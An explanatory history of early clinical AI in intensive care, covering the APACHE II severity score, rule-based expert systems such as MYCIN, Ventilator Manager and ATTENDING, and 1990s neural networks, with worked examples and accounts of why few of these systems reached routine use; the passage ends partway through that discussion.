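# Expert systems and neural networks in intensive care and surgery, 1980s to 2000s: what happened to early clinical AI

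## Background: intensive care, severity scores, expert systems and neural networks

From the 1970s to the early 2000s, researchers in medicine and computer science wrote programs to help doctors treat the sickest patients in hospital. Some programs advised on antibiotics, anaesthetics or the settings of a breathing machine. Others estimated the chance that a patient would die in intensive care or after an operation. Most of this work used expert systems or neural networks. An expert system gives advice by applying rules written down from human experts. A neural network learns from past cases by adjusting the weights of connections between layers of simple units. Few of these systems entered routine use, and people involved at the time disagree about why.

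### The intensive care unit

An intensive care unit (ICU) is the hospital ward for patients whose failing organs need constant monitoring or machine support. The speciality grew out of the polio epidemic in Copenhagen in the 1950s, when many patients at once lost the ability to breathe. *The Start of a Good Innings, 50 Years of Intensive Care Medicine* (White, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2026) credits the Danish doctor Bjørn Ibsen with conceiving it. American hospitals opened general units in 1958 and 1959. Hospitals across Europe, the United States and Australasia followed over the next decade or so (Vincent, 2013, *Critical care*).

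Machine support and constant monitoring both generate data. Hanson and Marshall (2001), in *Artificial intelligence applications in the intensive care unit*, trace the data-rich ICU to the 1960s, when electrodes for measuring gases in blood samples came into use. By 2001, the pumps, ventilators, oxygen sensors and heart monitors around a bed all stored electronic data and could pass it to a computer. No other ward had so much equipment attached to each patient. *Usability challenges with electronic health records (EHRs) during prerounding on pediatric inpatients* cites a count that found an average of 1,348 new data items per ICU patient per day.

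Much of this data never reached a computer in usable form. Hanson and Marshall describe nurses copying readings from monitors onto paper, losing some and averaging others. The sickest patients had the worst records because their nurses had the least time to write. To use a program for such a patient, someone often had to type in the numbers.

One of several hard decisions doctors faced in intensive care was whom to admit. Beds were expensive, and in some countries scarce. Johnson (2014), in *Mortality prediction and acuity assessment in critical care*, reports that in 1999 ICU beds made up as much as 20% of hospital beds in the United States but at most 2% in the United Kingdom, where ICU patients tended to be sicker.

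Staff also had to decide how to ventilate patients. A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs, and staff set the size of each breath, the number of breaths per minute, the share of oxygen and the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths. These choices are hardest in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure that usually needs a ventilator, because large breaths can injure lungs that are already damaged. Staff must then wean the patient, gradually withdrawing the ventilator until the patient breathes unaided. A patient weaned too early may need the breathing tube back, and one weaned too late spends extra days exposed to infection.

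Doctors and families also had to decide when treatment was only prolonging a death. Surgeons had to judge whether a frail patient would survive an emergency operation that offered the only chance of recovery.

William Knaus, an American intensive care doctor, had his first day in charge of an ICU in 1978. A patient in septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection, died that day despite intensive treatment. Knaus later wrote that the information in the room had been "impossible to organize and interpret within the time required". According to Johnson, no system then existed for grading how ill a patient was or for comparing that patient with similar past patients.

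### Severity scores and the APACHE II formula

Knaus and colleagues published the first version of APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) in 1981. It was a severity score, a number computed from a patient's measurements to indicate the risk of death. It required 34 physiological measurements, too many for most busy units. Knaus, Draper and Wagner cut these to 12 in *APACHE II* (1985), which drew on 5,815 ICU admissions at 13 hospitals. Later researchers tested their neural networks against APACHE II more often than against any other score.

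Staff take the worst value of each measurement in the first 24 hours and award up to four points for most of them, depending on how far the value lies from normal. Age adds up to six points and severe chronic illness up to five, for a maximum of 71. *Prevalence of deep vein thrombosis in acutely admitted ambulatory non-surgical intensive care*, a study that graded its patients this way, prints the points table, and an invented patient shows how it works. A 68-year-old arrives with pneumonia:

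| Measurement | Worst value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 39.5 °C | 3 |
| Mean blood pressure | 60 mm Hg | 2 |
| Heart rate | 125 per minute | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 36 per minute | 3 |
| Oxygen in arterial blood | 65 mm Hg | 1 |
| Acidity (pH) of arterial blood | 7.30 | 2 |
| White cell count | 18 thousand per mm³ | 1 |
| Consciousness (Glasgow scale, 15 is normal) | 14 | 1 |
| Sodium, potassium, creatinine, red cell share | normal | 0 |
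| Age | 68 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **20** |

Twenty points is not yet a risk of death. A formula, which ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator* sets out in full, makes the conversion:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.517 + 0.146 \times \text{score} + 0.603\ (\text{if after emergency surgery}) + \text{diagnosis term}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the patient dies in hospital, *p*/(1−*p*) is the odds of death, and ln is the natural logarithm. The diagnosis term is a fixed weight for the reason the patient came to the ICU, and it is zero for pneumonia. The right-hand side is −3.517 + 2.920 = −0.597. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 0.55, or a probability of about 36%. For a patient with the same 20 points after emergency surgery, and with the diagnosis term still zero, the sum is 0.006 and the risk is about 50%.

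The diagnosis can matter more than the score. Asthma carries a weight of −2.108, so an asthmatic with 20 points has a predicted risk of only about 6%. Knaus's team had to leave out 785 patients who had just had coronary bypass surgery, because the anaesthetic and the operation raised their scores but only 1.5% of them died.

The formula is a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted risk factors and converts the sum into a probability. Its weights are easy to interpret. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 1.16 for any patient, and emergency surgery multiplies them by about 1.8.

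A prediction of 36% means that about 36 of every 100 such patients are expected to die, but it does not identify which ones. Johnson reports that the critical care community came to agree that doctors should not use these models to predict an individual's death. Hospitals continued to use the models to compare a unit's death rate with the rate expected for its mix of patients.

### Expert systems: one rule by hand

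A severity score estimates a patient's risk but leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor. The builders of expert systems wanted a program that would also recommend treatment. Hanson and Marshall give an example of a rule that such a program might contain: if the wedge pressure is at most 5 mm Hg and the cardiac output is under 2 L/min, give 10 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight.

Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute, around five litres in a resting adult. Wedge pressure indicates how well the left side of the heart is filling. To measure it, a doctor threads a thin tube through a large vein and the right side of the heart into the artery that feeds the lungs, then inflates a small balloon until the tip wedges in a branch. With the flow blocked, the tip registers the pressure on the far side of the lungs. A low reading suggests that too little blood is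 reaching the heart. Extra fluid should then raise the output, because a fuller heart beats more forcefully, up to a point.

Suppose a patient weighs 70 kg and has a wedge pressure of 4 and a cardiac output of 1.8. The program checks whether the wedge pressure is at most 5 and the cardiac output is below 2. Both conditions hold, so it recommends 10 mL per kg, or 700 mL.

If the wedge pressure were 6 and the output 1.5, the patient's circulation would be worse, but the pressure condition would fail and the rule would produce no advice. The heart muscle may be failing, in which case more fluid could back up into the lungs. The program needs another rule for that patient, and more for the patients that rule misses. Working systems could hold hundreds of rules, with the conclusion of one serving as a condition in the next. *Artificial Intelligence in the Intensive Care Unit* (Gutierrez, 2020)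 describes the early programs for ventilators and ARDS as if-then-else sequences of this kind.

Sharp cut-offs were an obvious weakness, since a patient with a wedge pressure of 5.1 is hardly different from one at 4.9. Some engineers turned to fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. A pressure of 5.5 then counts as somewhat low and somewhat normal, and the program scales its response to match.

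Clinical decision support is the general name for software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. It can apply the same rule in different ways. In a standalone consultation program, the doctor types in the wedge pressure and cardiac output and reads the advice. MYCIN, Stanford University's program for advising on infections, worked this way. A computerised protocol has rules detailed enough for a computer to issue the next treatment instruction from the patient's data, so "give 700 mL" would appear at the bedside for a nurse to carry out or decline. A closed-loop system measures the patient and adjusts the treatment without waiting for a person, so it would start the pump itself.

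Rules also become outdated. Doctors widely measured wedge pressure in the 1980s, but Vincent notes that later trials found that routinely inserting the tube used to measure it had no benefit and led to more complications and higher costs. A program that depended on the reading would have needed rewriting.

### Neural networks: a very small one

Hanson and Marshall contrast their fluid rule with a relationship learned from data. Software analysing the monitoring record of one patient, Mr Smith, might discover that his cardiac output drops below 3 L/min whenever his wedge pressure falls below 8. Neural networks also learn from data, though intensive care researchers mostly trained them on records from many patients.

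A network has input units for the patient's measurements, one or more layers of hidden units, and an output unit, here for the predicted risk of death. Each connection between units has a weight. A hidden unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1 with the same S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a probability. The output unit does the same with the values from the hidden units.

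As an invented example, a small network could predict death from temperature alone. The input is the patient's temperature minus 37 °C. Hidden unit A multiplies the input by 4 and subtracts 8, so it switches on only in a high fever. Hidden unit B multiplies the input by −4 and subtracts 8, so it switches on only when the patient is very cold. The output unit adds three times A to three times B and subtracts 3.

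| Temperature | Unit A | Unit B | Sum at the output | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 °C | 0.00 | 0.98 | −0.05 | 49% |
| 37 °C | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 | 5% |
| 40 °C | 0.98 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 49% |

A logistic regression with temperature as its only risk factor cannot produce the U-shape in this table. It has one weight for temperature, so the predicted risk must either rise all the way or fall all the way. Statisticians can get round this by preparing the data. Knaus's team did so by hand in APACHE II, which awards points for temperatures on both sides of normal, whereas a network can find the U-shape in the cases. A network can also find interactions, where one measurement matters more in the presence of another, while a statistician has to add them to a logistic regression by hand. Without its hidden layer, a network of this type is simply a logistic regression.

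The weights start as small random numbers and are adjusted in training. The computer takes a past patient, compares the predicted risk with what happened, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose the toy network predicted a 49% risk for a patient at 40 °C who died. The right answer was 100%, so the error was 0.51. With a step size of 0.1, a common rule raises the weight from unit A to the output by 0.1 × 0.51 × 0.98, from 3 to 3.05, and moves the constant from −3 to −2.95. The prediction for the next patient at 40 °C is then 51%. Back-propagation, the usual training method, passes the error back through the hidden layer so that its weights shift too. The computer repeats this over all the cases, often thousands of times.

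A neural network is more flexible than a logistic regression but has many more weights to estimate. With 20 inputs, a logistic regression has 21 numbers to estimate, while a network with ten hidden units has 221. A doctor cannot tell from any single one of the network's weights how much blood pressure counts. Hanson and Marshall call this opacity the major weakness of the method.

### How to tell whether a prediction is any good

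A useful model gives higher risks to the patients who die than to those who live. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 70% and 30%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. Of the six possible pairs of a patient who died and a survivor, the patient who died had the higher risk in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

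In *Pre-operative risk scores for the prediction of outcome in elderly people*, researchers scored 187 general surgical patients before their operations. APACHE II predicted deaths and complications within 30 days with an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.777 for the simple fitness grade that anaesthetists assign. The researchers still advised using the score cautiously and never in place of clinical judgement.

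Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the death rates that follow, which is separate from how well a model distinguishes patients who die from those who live. Johnson illustrates the difference with four cases, two of each outcome, taken here as death and survival. One model gives an 80% risk of death to both patients who die and 40% to both who live. Its AUC is a perfect 1.0, but its risks add up to 2.4 deaths when only two occurred. Another model gives everyone 50%, so its total is exactly right but it cannot tell the patients apart. Rescaling can correct the first model's risks but cannot make the second model distinguish between patients.

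A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training cases and so does worse on new patients. If a training set had 40 patients, and the three with a sodium level of exactly 141 all happened to die, a network with 221 weights could learn to treat 141 as a danger sign. It would then predict outcomes very well for those 40 patients but worse for the next 40. To guard against this, researchers hold some patients back from training. Gutierrez reports that they commonly train on 70% or 80% of the cases and test on the rest.

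Patients held back for testing still come from the same hospitals and years as the rest. External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from another place or time. It matters for APACHE II because the score's original AUC of 0.863 came from the same patients used to build the formula, according to ClinCalc. In the later independent studies that Johnson lists, the AUC ranged from 0.702 in 302 American patients to 0.888 in 1,316 Thai patients.

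Calibration transferred less well. In 141,106 British admissions between 1995 and 2003, about 20% more patients died than APACHE II predicted. In Scotland from 2007 to 2009, it predicted too many deaths. Harrison, Lone and colleagues (2014), in *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, found an average predicted risk of 33.0%, an actual death rate of 29.7% and an AUC of 0.806. Any new model trained on local patients, neural network or not, can easily beat an old formula that has drifted like this.

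### From rules to networks, 1970s to early 2000s

Rule-based programs came first. The main publications on MYCIN and its American contemporaries date from 1975 to the mid-1980s, and APACHE II appeared at the end of that period. Neural networks reached clinical medicine around 1990. A network for diagnosing heart attacks appeared in 1991 and one for predicting ICU deaths in 1993. In 1996 *The Lancet* published a network for predicting the outcome of critically ill patients, which its developers had tried on 258 patients.

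Hanson and Marshall reviewed the field in 2001 and found that medicine had not widely accepted artificial intelligence, and that many of the studies were small demonstrations with no side-by-side comparison against usual care. They still expected neural networks and fuzzy controllers to be built into the monitors and pumps of a "smart" ICU. Johnson wrote in 2014 that researchers had done a great deal of work on more complicated prediction models as clinical databases grew, but that these models had largely not passed into clinical practice. In 2020 Gutierrez cited several published studies but still described the introduction of machine learning to the ICU as being in its infancy.

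## What the builders hoped for and what they built

### The case for a computer consultant

In 1970 William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University in Boston, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on medicine and the computer. He expected computing to have its greatest effect by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician", and predicted that by 2000 computers would have an entirely new role as an extension of the doctor's mind. He thought medical schools could then spend more of their teaching on the social and psychological side of care. Schwartz also expected psychological, organisational, legal and economic problems, and thought doctors would accept the technology only if its promoters dealt with them. Szolovits and Pauker later called the article a "clarion call" in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in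 Medicine Revisited*.

Schwartz had good reasons, since American politicians had committed to extending health care to many more people and somebody had to provide it. Kulikowski, co-author of a toolkit for building medical expert systems, described expert consultation as "scarce, expensive, yet critical". A program that held a specialist's knowledge could in principle serve any hospital with a terminal at any hour.

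Doctors also had more to remember than any one person could. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) cited a maxim among doctors that one has to think of a disease to recognise it. A doctor who sees tuberculous meningitis once in a career may not think of it, but a program with a rule for the disease applies that rule to every case. In one of the paper's cases, the easily missed clue was that the patient had had a headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission.

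Szolovits and Pauker recall that by the early 1970s expert systems had matched human specialists in symbolic mathematics and in working out chemical structures. Attempts in medicine went back further and used other methods. According to *Digital Futures Past* (2019), Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted used computers to bring Bayesian logic into diagnosis, revising the probability of each disease with each new finding. Others applied the approach to congenital heart disease and to acute abdominal pain, for which a team in Leeds built the best-known program.

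Schwartz returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), written with Patil and Szolovits, two computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They judged that the mathematical methods of the 1960s had little practical value outside very narrow fields. Researchers had concluded that a program would need to imitate how experts think, and in the early 1970s they began to study experienced clinicians at work.

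Some early results were impressive. Researchers at Tufts and elsewhere in Boston wrote a program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, to adjust the dose of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. In 1976 they collected a month of records from a cardiology service and ran the program on all 19 patients taking the drug who were not on a stable routine dose. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care*, report that it detected all four patients who developed poisoning, each before the doctors had, and raised no false alarms in the other 15. They add that the program ignored many conditions that complicate treatment, such as a pacemaker. The researchers had also run it after the event, so nobody acted on its advice.

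### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN made medical expert systems famous. A group of doctors and computer scientists at Stanford began discussing it in 1972, and Edward Shortliffe described a working version in his 1974 doctoral dissertation. The program advised on antibiotics, at first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they must choose drugs that cover the organisms they think are likely.

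MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. Its top rule was, roughly, that if the patient has an organism that needs treatment, the program should find the best treatment. To apply this rule, MYCIN had to establish whether there was such an organism, so it looked for rules that could help settle that. Those rules had conditions of their own, which led to further rules. When the program needed a fact that no rule could supply, it asked the doctor. A consultation was a numbered series of these questions, such as whether the patient had recently had a persistent headache or was already taking an antibiotic, and the doctor typed in the answers.

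One of MYCIN's rules, which Rennels and Miller print in English, is that if the organism stains gram-positive, is round, and grows in clumps, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is *Staphylococcus*. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could ask why, and MYCIN would translate the rule it had used into English.

The strength of 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Shortliffe's group invented certainty factors because the infection specialists who supplied the rules, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, talked about findings that "suggest" or lend credence to a conclusion. The group first considered ordinary probabilities but came to reject a purely probabilistic interpretation of the numbers.

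Suppose the doctor is certain of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 certain that the organism grows in clumps. MYCIN takes the weakest of the three conditions, 0.8, and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$$

Now suppose that another rule, invented here, also points to *Staphylococcus* and contributes 0.4. For two pieces of supporting evidence *X* and *Y*, the combined certainty is *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*):

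$$0.56 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.56) = 0.736$$

The new evidence removes 40% of the remaining doubt. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can approach 1 but never pass it. MYCIN also ignored any condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less, so it did not ask the doctor questions that could hardly affect the result.

The builders list the scheme's flaws in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise the certainty to 0.999. The original program subtracted the evidence against an organism from the evidence for it, so one contrary rule of strength 0.8 reduced the certainty to 0.199, just below the cut-off, and MYCIN dropped an organism that nearly all the evidence favoured. In about 1977 William van Melle changed the formula to divide the difference by one minus the smaller of the two numbers. The same evidence then gave 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99.

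Other problems remained, including that a certainty factor combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss. The rule for burned patients, for example, gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resistant to common antibiotics. In 1976 Shortliffe described five alternative schemes in an internal memo, but the group adopted none, largely because MYCIN's decisions were already good. Heckerman and Shortliffe later argued in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks, which are based on probability theory, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

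### The blinded test

The Stanford team's first evaluation of MYCIN, on blood infections, gave encouraging results that were hard to interpret because the study was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each case. The team's later evaluation, on meningitis, was much better designed.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten hard-to-diagnose patients from the records of a county hospital. They included at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. The physicians running the study wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the start of treatment, and Yu and colleagues ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program.

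The same summaries went to five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a senior fellow in the speciality, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. Each judge wrote their own recommendation, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

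| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
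| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but its lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but the student's low score alone accounts for about half of the variation between them. The result is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists in these ten cases, but weak evidence that it prescribed better.

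The ratings also show that the specialists often disagreed. The judges rejected nearly half of the Stanford faculty's prescriptions, although three of the faculty would have qualified as judges themselves. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, and in each it had recommended penicillin alone while at least half of the judges preferred to start with two drugs. The hospital's own doctors had covered every organism by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of these a single drug or none would have been enough.

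Because the team supplied written summaries, the test could not show whether a doctor on a busy ward would collect the information, type it in, or follow the advice. Yu and colleagues said it was still an open question whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal position would be. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described MYCIN as operational in a research setting and said routine use would await further evaluation. It never entered routine care. Hersh, an informatics professor who joined the field in the late 1980s, writes that MYCIN and similar diagnostic programs never achieved significant adoption.

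MYCIN's developers released EMYCIN, a version of the program that others could fill with rules from their own field. Wyatt credits EMYCIN with setting off widespread experiments with expert systems in universities and companies in the early 1980s. Companies used rule-based systems to trace faults in telephone lines, schedule maintenance for power stations and configure computers. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits found it ironic that a method developed for medicine had nearly all its successes in other fields.

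### Following a patient over time: Ventilator Manager

MYCIN used a patient's data from one moment to give one recommendation. That is of limited use in an ICU, where a patient's condition may change within minutes and the response to the last treatment is often the best guide to the next.

Lawrence Fagan, then a graduate student at Stanford, took up this problem at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. John Osborn, who directed the unit for patients recovering from heart surgery, had built a computer monitoring system that was already in routine use but sometimes produced more data than doctors in training could interpret. Between 1978 and 1980, Fagan worked with Osborn and others on Ventilator Manager (VM), a program to interpret the data and advise on each patient's breathing machine. *Extensions to the Rule-Based Formalism for a Monitoring Task*, by Fagan, Kunz and colleagues, describes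 it in detail.

VM automatically received new data every two or ten minutes, including heart rate, blood pressure, the flow and pressure of air in the breathing tube, and oxygen and carbon dioxide concentrations. Computers at the hospital passed the data to a larger machine at Stanford, where VM ran. Fagan's group wanted to avoid interrupting nurses and doctors with questions, so the program had to work without the typed answers that MYCIN depended on.

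On each cycle, VM first discarded readings that looked like measurement errors. It then identified the patient's stage of treatment, from full mechanical ventilation, through a mode in which the ventilator responds to the patient's own efforts, to breathing through a T-piece. A T-piece supplies oxygen to the breathing tube while the patient breathes unaided, and a patient who copes with it can usually have the tube removed. VM then updated the values it expected for the patient's stage, checked the patient's heart, circulation and breathing, and compared the current treatment with the longer-term goal.

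The stages let the builders write fewer rules. A rule could require an "acceptable" heart rate, and other rules defined what was acceptable at each stage. For a patient newly on full ventilation, that meant 60 to 110 beats per minute. When the patient came off the machine, VM raised the upper limit for exhaled carbon dioxide, since some build-up is normal at that point.

Other rules used changes over time. VM classed the circulation as stable if the heart rate and blood pressures were acceptable and, over the last 15 minutes, the pulse had changed by less than 20 beats per minute and the average blood pressure by less than 15 mm Hg. If the circulation was stable, the patient was breathing enough at an acceptable rate, and the assisted mode had lasted more than 30 minutes, VM suggested trying the T-piece.

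In a printed record from one patient, VM suggested a T-piece trial at 16:40, provided that the patient's arterial oxygen was above 70 on no more than 40% oxygen, the patient was awake, and the heart tracing was stable. VM could not check these conditions, so it left them to the doctor. At 18:00 it reported that the patient was breathing too much and suggested smaller or slower breaths. At 18:10 it inferred from the readings that staff had started the trial, and at 18:17 it reported that the patient was breathing too little.

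Ninety minutes passed between the suggestion and the trial. Fagan and colleagues knew that staff could have reasons for such delays that no sensor would detect, and they mention staff who put off T-piece trials to avoid disturbing the patient in the next bed. VM therefore kept separate records of the treatment the patient was receiving and the treatment its rules recommended. The builders also wrote the rules so that acceptable readings were enough to start a trial, but only very high or very low ones would end it. This kept small changes in the readings from repeatedly reversing the advice.

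Research clinicians assessed VM's output on patient data from the San Francisco unit, but VM remained a prototype. In 1988, Rennels and Miller reviewed it along with other programs for anaesthesia, ventilation and heart care, and reported that none were in clinical operation.

Scientists at the same hospital took a more modest approach with a rule-based alarm that recognised 23 problems, from a leak around the breathing tube to a patient who might be shivering or frightened. They ran it for six months with 157 heart surgery patients and asked the nurses about the 476 alarms it raised. The kinds of alarm the nurses valued most occurred fewer than six times a month. The nurses regarded the system as a useful backup on those occasions.

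### Criticising the anaesthetist's plan: ATTENDING

Perry Miller, an anaesthetist and computer scientist at Yale, doubted that doctors wanted a program to tell them what to do. Anaesthetists in particular can often choose between several reasonable plans for the same patient. In his program, ATTENDING, the doctor proposed a plan and the program commented on it.

The doctor used ATTENDING's menus to describe the patient, the operation, and the intended drugs and techniques. The program stored the possible anaesthetics as a network of choices. One branch led to general anaesthesia and another to regional, and each led to further choices about how to put the patient to sleep, place the breathing tube and keep the patient unconscious. A complete plan was a path through the network, and each step had a list of risks for different kinds of patient. The program traced the doctor's path, looked for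 less risky ones, refined the comparison with rules about the particular circumstances, and wrote its comments in ordinary prose.

Rennels and Miller give the example of a man with severe asthma who may also have lost fluid or blood. The doctor plans to anesthetize him with thiopental. ATTENDING warns that thiopental could conceivably tighten his airways and might lower his blood pressure. It suggests ketamine instead, because ketamine supports blood pressure and relaxes the airways, but leaves the decision to the doctor.

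ATTENDING did more than an anaesthetic program by Harrison and Johnson, whose first version dates from 1980. Their program held about a thousand rules, most of which linked one feature of the patient to one reminder, such as "avoid vasopressors". Reminders could contradict each other, and the user mostly had to resolve the conflicts.

Miller later extended his method to ventilators in a program called VQ-ATTENDING, which worked out the goals of treatment before commenting on the doctor's settings. In one example, the patient had dangerously little oxygen in the blood and high pressure inside the skull. The doctor proposed to keep the oxygen supply at 60% and slightly raise the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths. VQ-ATTENDING gave priority to adequate oxygen and suggested 100% oxygen until the patient was stable, adding that higher lung pressure might worsen the pressure in the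 skull.

Both programs were research prototypes. Rennels and Miller, one of whom built ATTENDING, say that such projects aimed to learn what the problems were by writing partial solutions, not to produce finished products. By that standard ATTENDING succeeded, since it demonstrated a new way to give advice. Doctors who hoped for a tool to use in the operating theatre could reasonably have expected more.

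### Reasoning against the clock: Guardian

VM reapplied its rules at each reading, which worked because it had few rules and few signals. Data could arrive faster than a program with broader knowledge could reason about them. Barbara Hayes-Roth's group at Stanford designed Guardian to address this problem.

If the patient's oxygen level drops while such a program is working out the cause of a slow rise in temperature, and the program finishes its tasks in order, it may reach the right diagnosis only after the patient has been harmed. Uckun, who himself worked at Stanford, describes the remedy in *Intelligent systems in patient monitoring and therapy management* (1994) as managing the program's own resources. The program watches the most important signals more closely and the others less often, postpones work that can wait, and gives a quick response when a full analysis would take too long.

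Guardian took in data about patients recovering from heart surgery, and its knowledge covered only their care. Hayes-Roth's group tested it on simulated patients, and it too remained a research system.

Uckun surveyed 32 projects of this general kind in 1992. Twenty of them dealt with ventilators or with monitoring the heart and circulation in the ICU. None used MYCIN's style of consultation, which researchers had by then nicknamed the Greek oracle. Uckun still found that successful systems in actual use were "few and far between". One exception was a ventilator adviser at LDS Hospital in Utah, the home of the HELP hospital information system.

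### Learning from cases instead of writing rules

Schwartz had not given up his forecast by 1987. That year, he, Patil and Szolovits thought it still possible that a range of programs would greatly assist doctors by 2000, but highly unlikely that this would happen much sooner.

They were more pessimistic about rules. Whoever writes a rule has to foresee how it will interact with all the others, even though each one looks self-contained, and a new rule can upset conclusions the program used to get right. MYCIN grew from 200 rules in 1975 to about 500, which makes nearly 125,000 possible pairs. Experts also could not always supply the rules. Fagan's group found that clinicians tended to continue a treatment they had recently begun even after circumstances had changed. The clinicians admitted the habit but struggled to say what would make them stop.

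Neural networks appeared to avoid these problems, since they learn from past cases and do not need an expert to state rules. If treatment improves, the developers can retrain the network on recent patients instead of searching hundreds of rules for the ones that are out of date.

Intensive care looked like a good place to try neural networks. Death is a clear outcome that hospitals already recorded, and a network could learn from the same kind of data that Knaus's team had collected to build APACHE II. Advocates hoped for better predictions as well as less labour.

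The idea of learning from patient records was older than the expert systems. In 1970 Kulikowski published on pattern-recognition programs that turned a patient's findings into a mathematical score and used it to rank the possible diagnoses. He later criticised them as a "black box" approach to medical reasoning. The neural networks of the 1990s had a better training method and ran on faster computers, but they had the same drawback. A doctor could ask MYCIN for the rule that pointed to *Staphylococcus*, but could see only numerical weights in a neural network.

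The new approach also depended on data that most hospitals did not yet have in usable form. About fifteen years after their 1978 survey of medical expert systems, Szolovits and Pauker called this perhaps the greatest limitation on any kind of computer advice. They expected developers to rely increasingly on general hospital information systems, but thought doctors in most places would still be typing in patients' details by hand for at least another decade.

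## Five explanations of why most systems were not adopted

In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine: The Challenges Ahead* (1996), Enrico Coiera, a doctor and informatics researcher, reviewed 25 years of research. He called the work a remarkable achievement but judged that the field had not succeeded, "if success is judged as making an impact on the practice of medicine". He thought researchers had turned inward, to problems that lay between medicine and computer science, and hoped that the growing emphasis on evidence-based practice would bring them back to problems that mattered to doctors.

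People who agreed that the field had made little impact gave different reasons for it. Others thought the research had succeeded in ways the first group overlooked.

### Experts were at hand, and simple methods did as well

Hanson and Marshall named three obstacles to medical expert systems: doctors can tolerate very little error, most hospitals already have experts to ask, and regulators' requirements are complex.

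A program adds less where experts are already available. One that prescribes as well as an infection specialist is valuable in a small hospital without such a specialist, but much less so at a hospital like Stanford's, where a doctor in doubt could telephone the infectious disease faculty. Schwartz had started from the opposite premise in 1970, that expertise was scarce, but he was considering the whole American population, while Hanson and Marshall wrote from the anaesthesia department of a university hospital, where a specialist is rarely far away.

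The small margin for error makes adoption harder. A doctor who can consult a specialist gains little from a program's good advice and still risks harm from its mistakes. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also set strict requirements for new medical technology. Hanson and Marshall thought medicine was right to be conservative but found it paradoxical that automated trains, lifts and helicopters already used fuzzy controllers and neural networks.

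A similar argument applies to prediction, where a neural network has to improve on a score that a doctor can add up by hand. A complicated method can even do worse than a simple one. The simplest Bayesian diagnostic programs treat each symptom as separate evidence. This is wrong because symptoms such as fever and sweating tend to occur together, so the program counts the same evidence twice. Estimating how symptoms occur together would be more correct, but with 20 symptoms there are 190 pairs to estimate for every disease. According to van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, the simple version tends to perform better unless the developers have extensive patient records to estimate these relationships from.

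Hanson and Marshall expected the obstacles to be temporary. Medical schools were training fewer experts, which could make the software worth its cost in some places, and the programs might one day match or surpass specialists. They also thought telemedicine, in which doctors treat patients remotely, might make expert systems more acceptable.

### Nobody showed that they helped patients

Jeremy Wyatt had himself built an expert system, ACORN, with a colleague, Emerson. The rule-based program advised on which patients to admit to a coronary care unit. In 1995 he published a sceptical commentary on neural networks in *The Lancet*. He also wrote a *BMJ* commentary that year with the statistician Douglas Altman on whether prognostic models, formulas such as APACHE II that predict a patient's outcome, were "clinically useful or quickly forgotten". Wyatt and Altman thought doctors had good reason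 to ignore most of these models, because the developers had seldom shown that the predictions held for new patients or led to better decisions.

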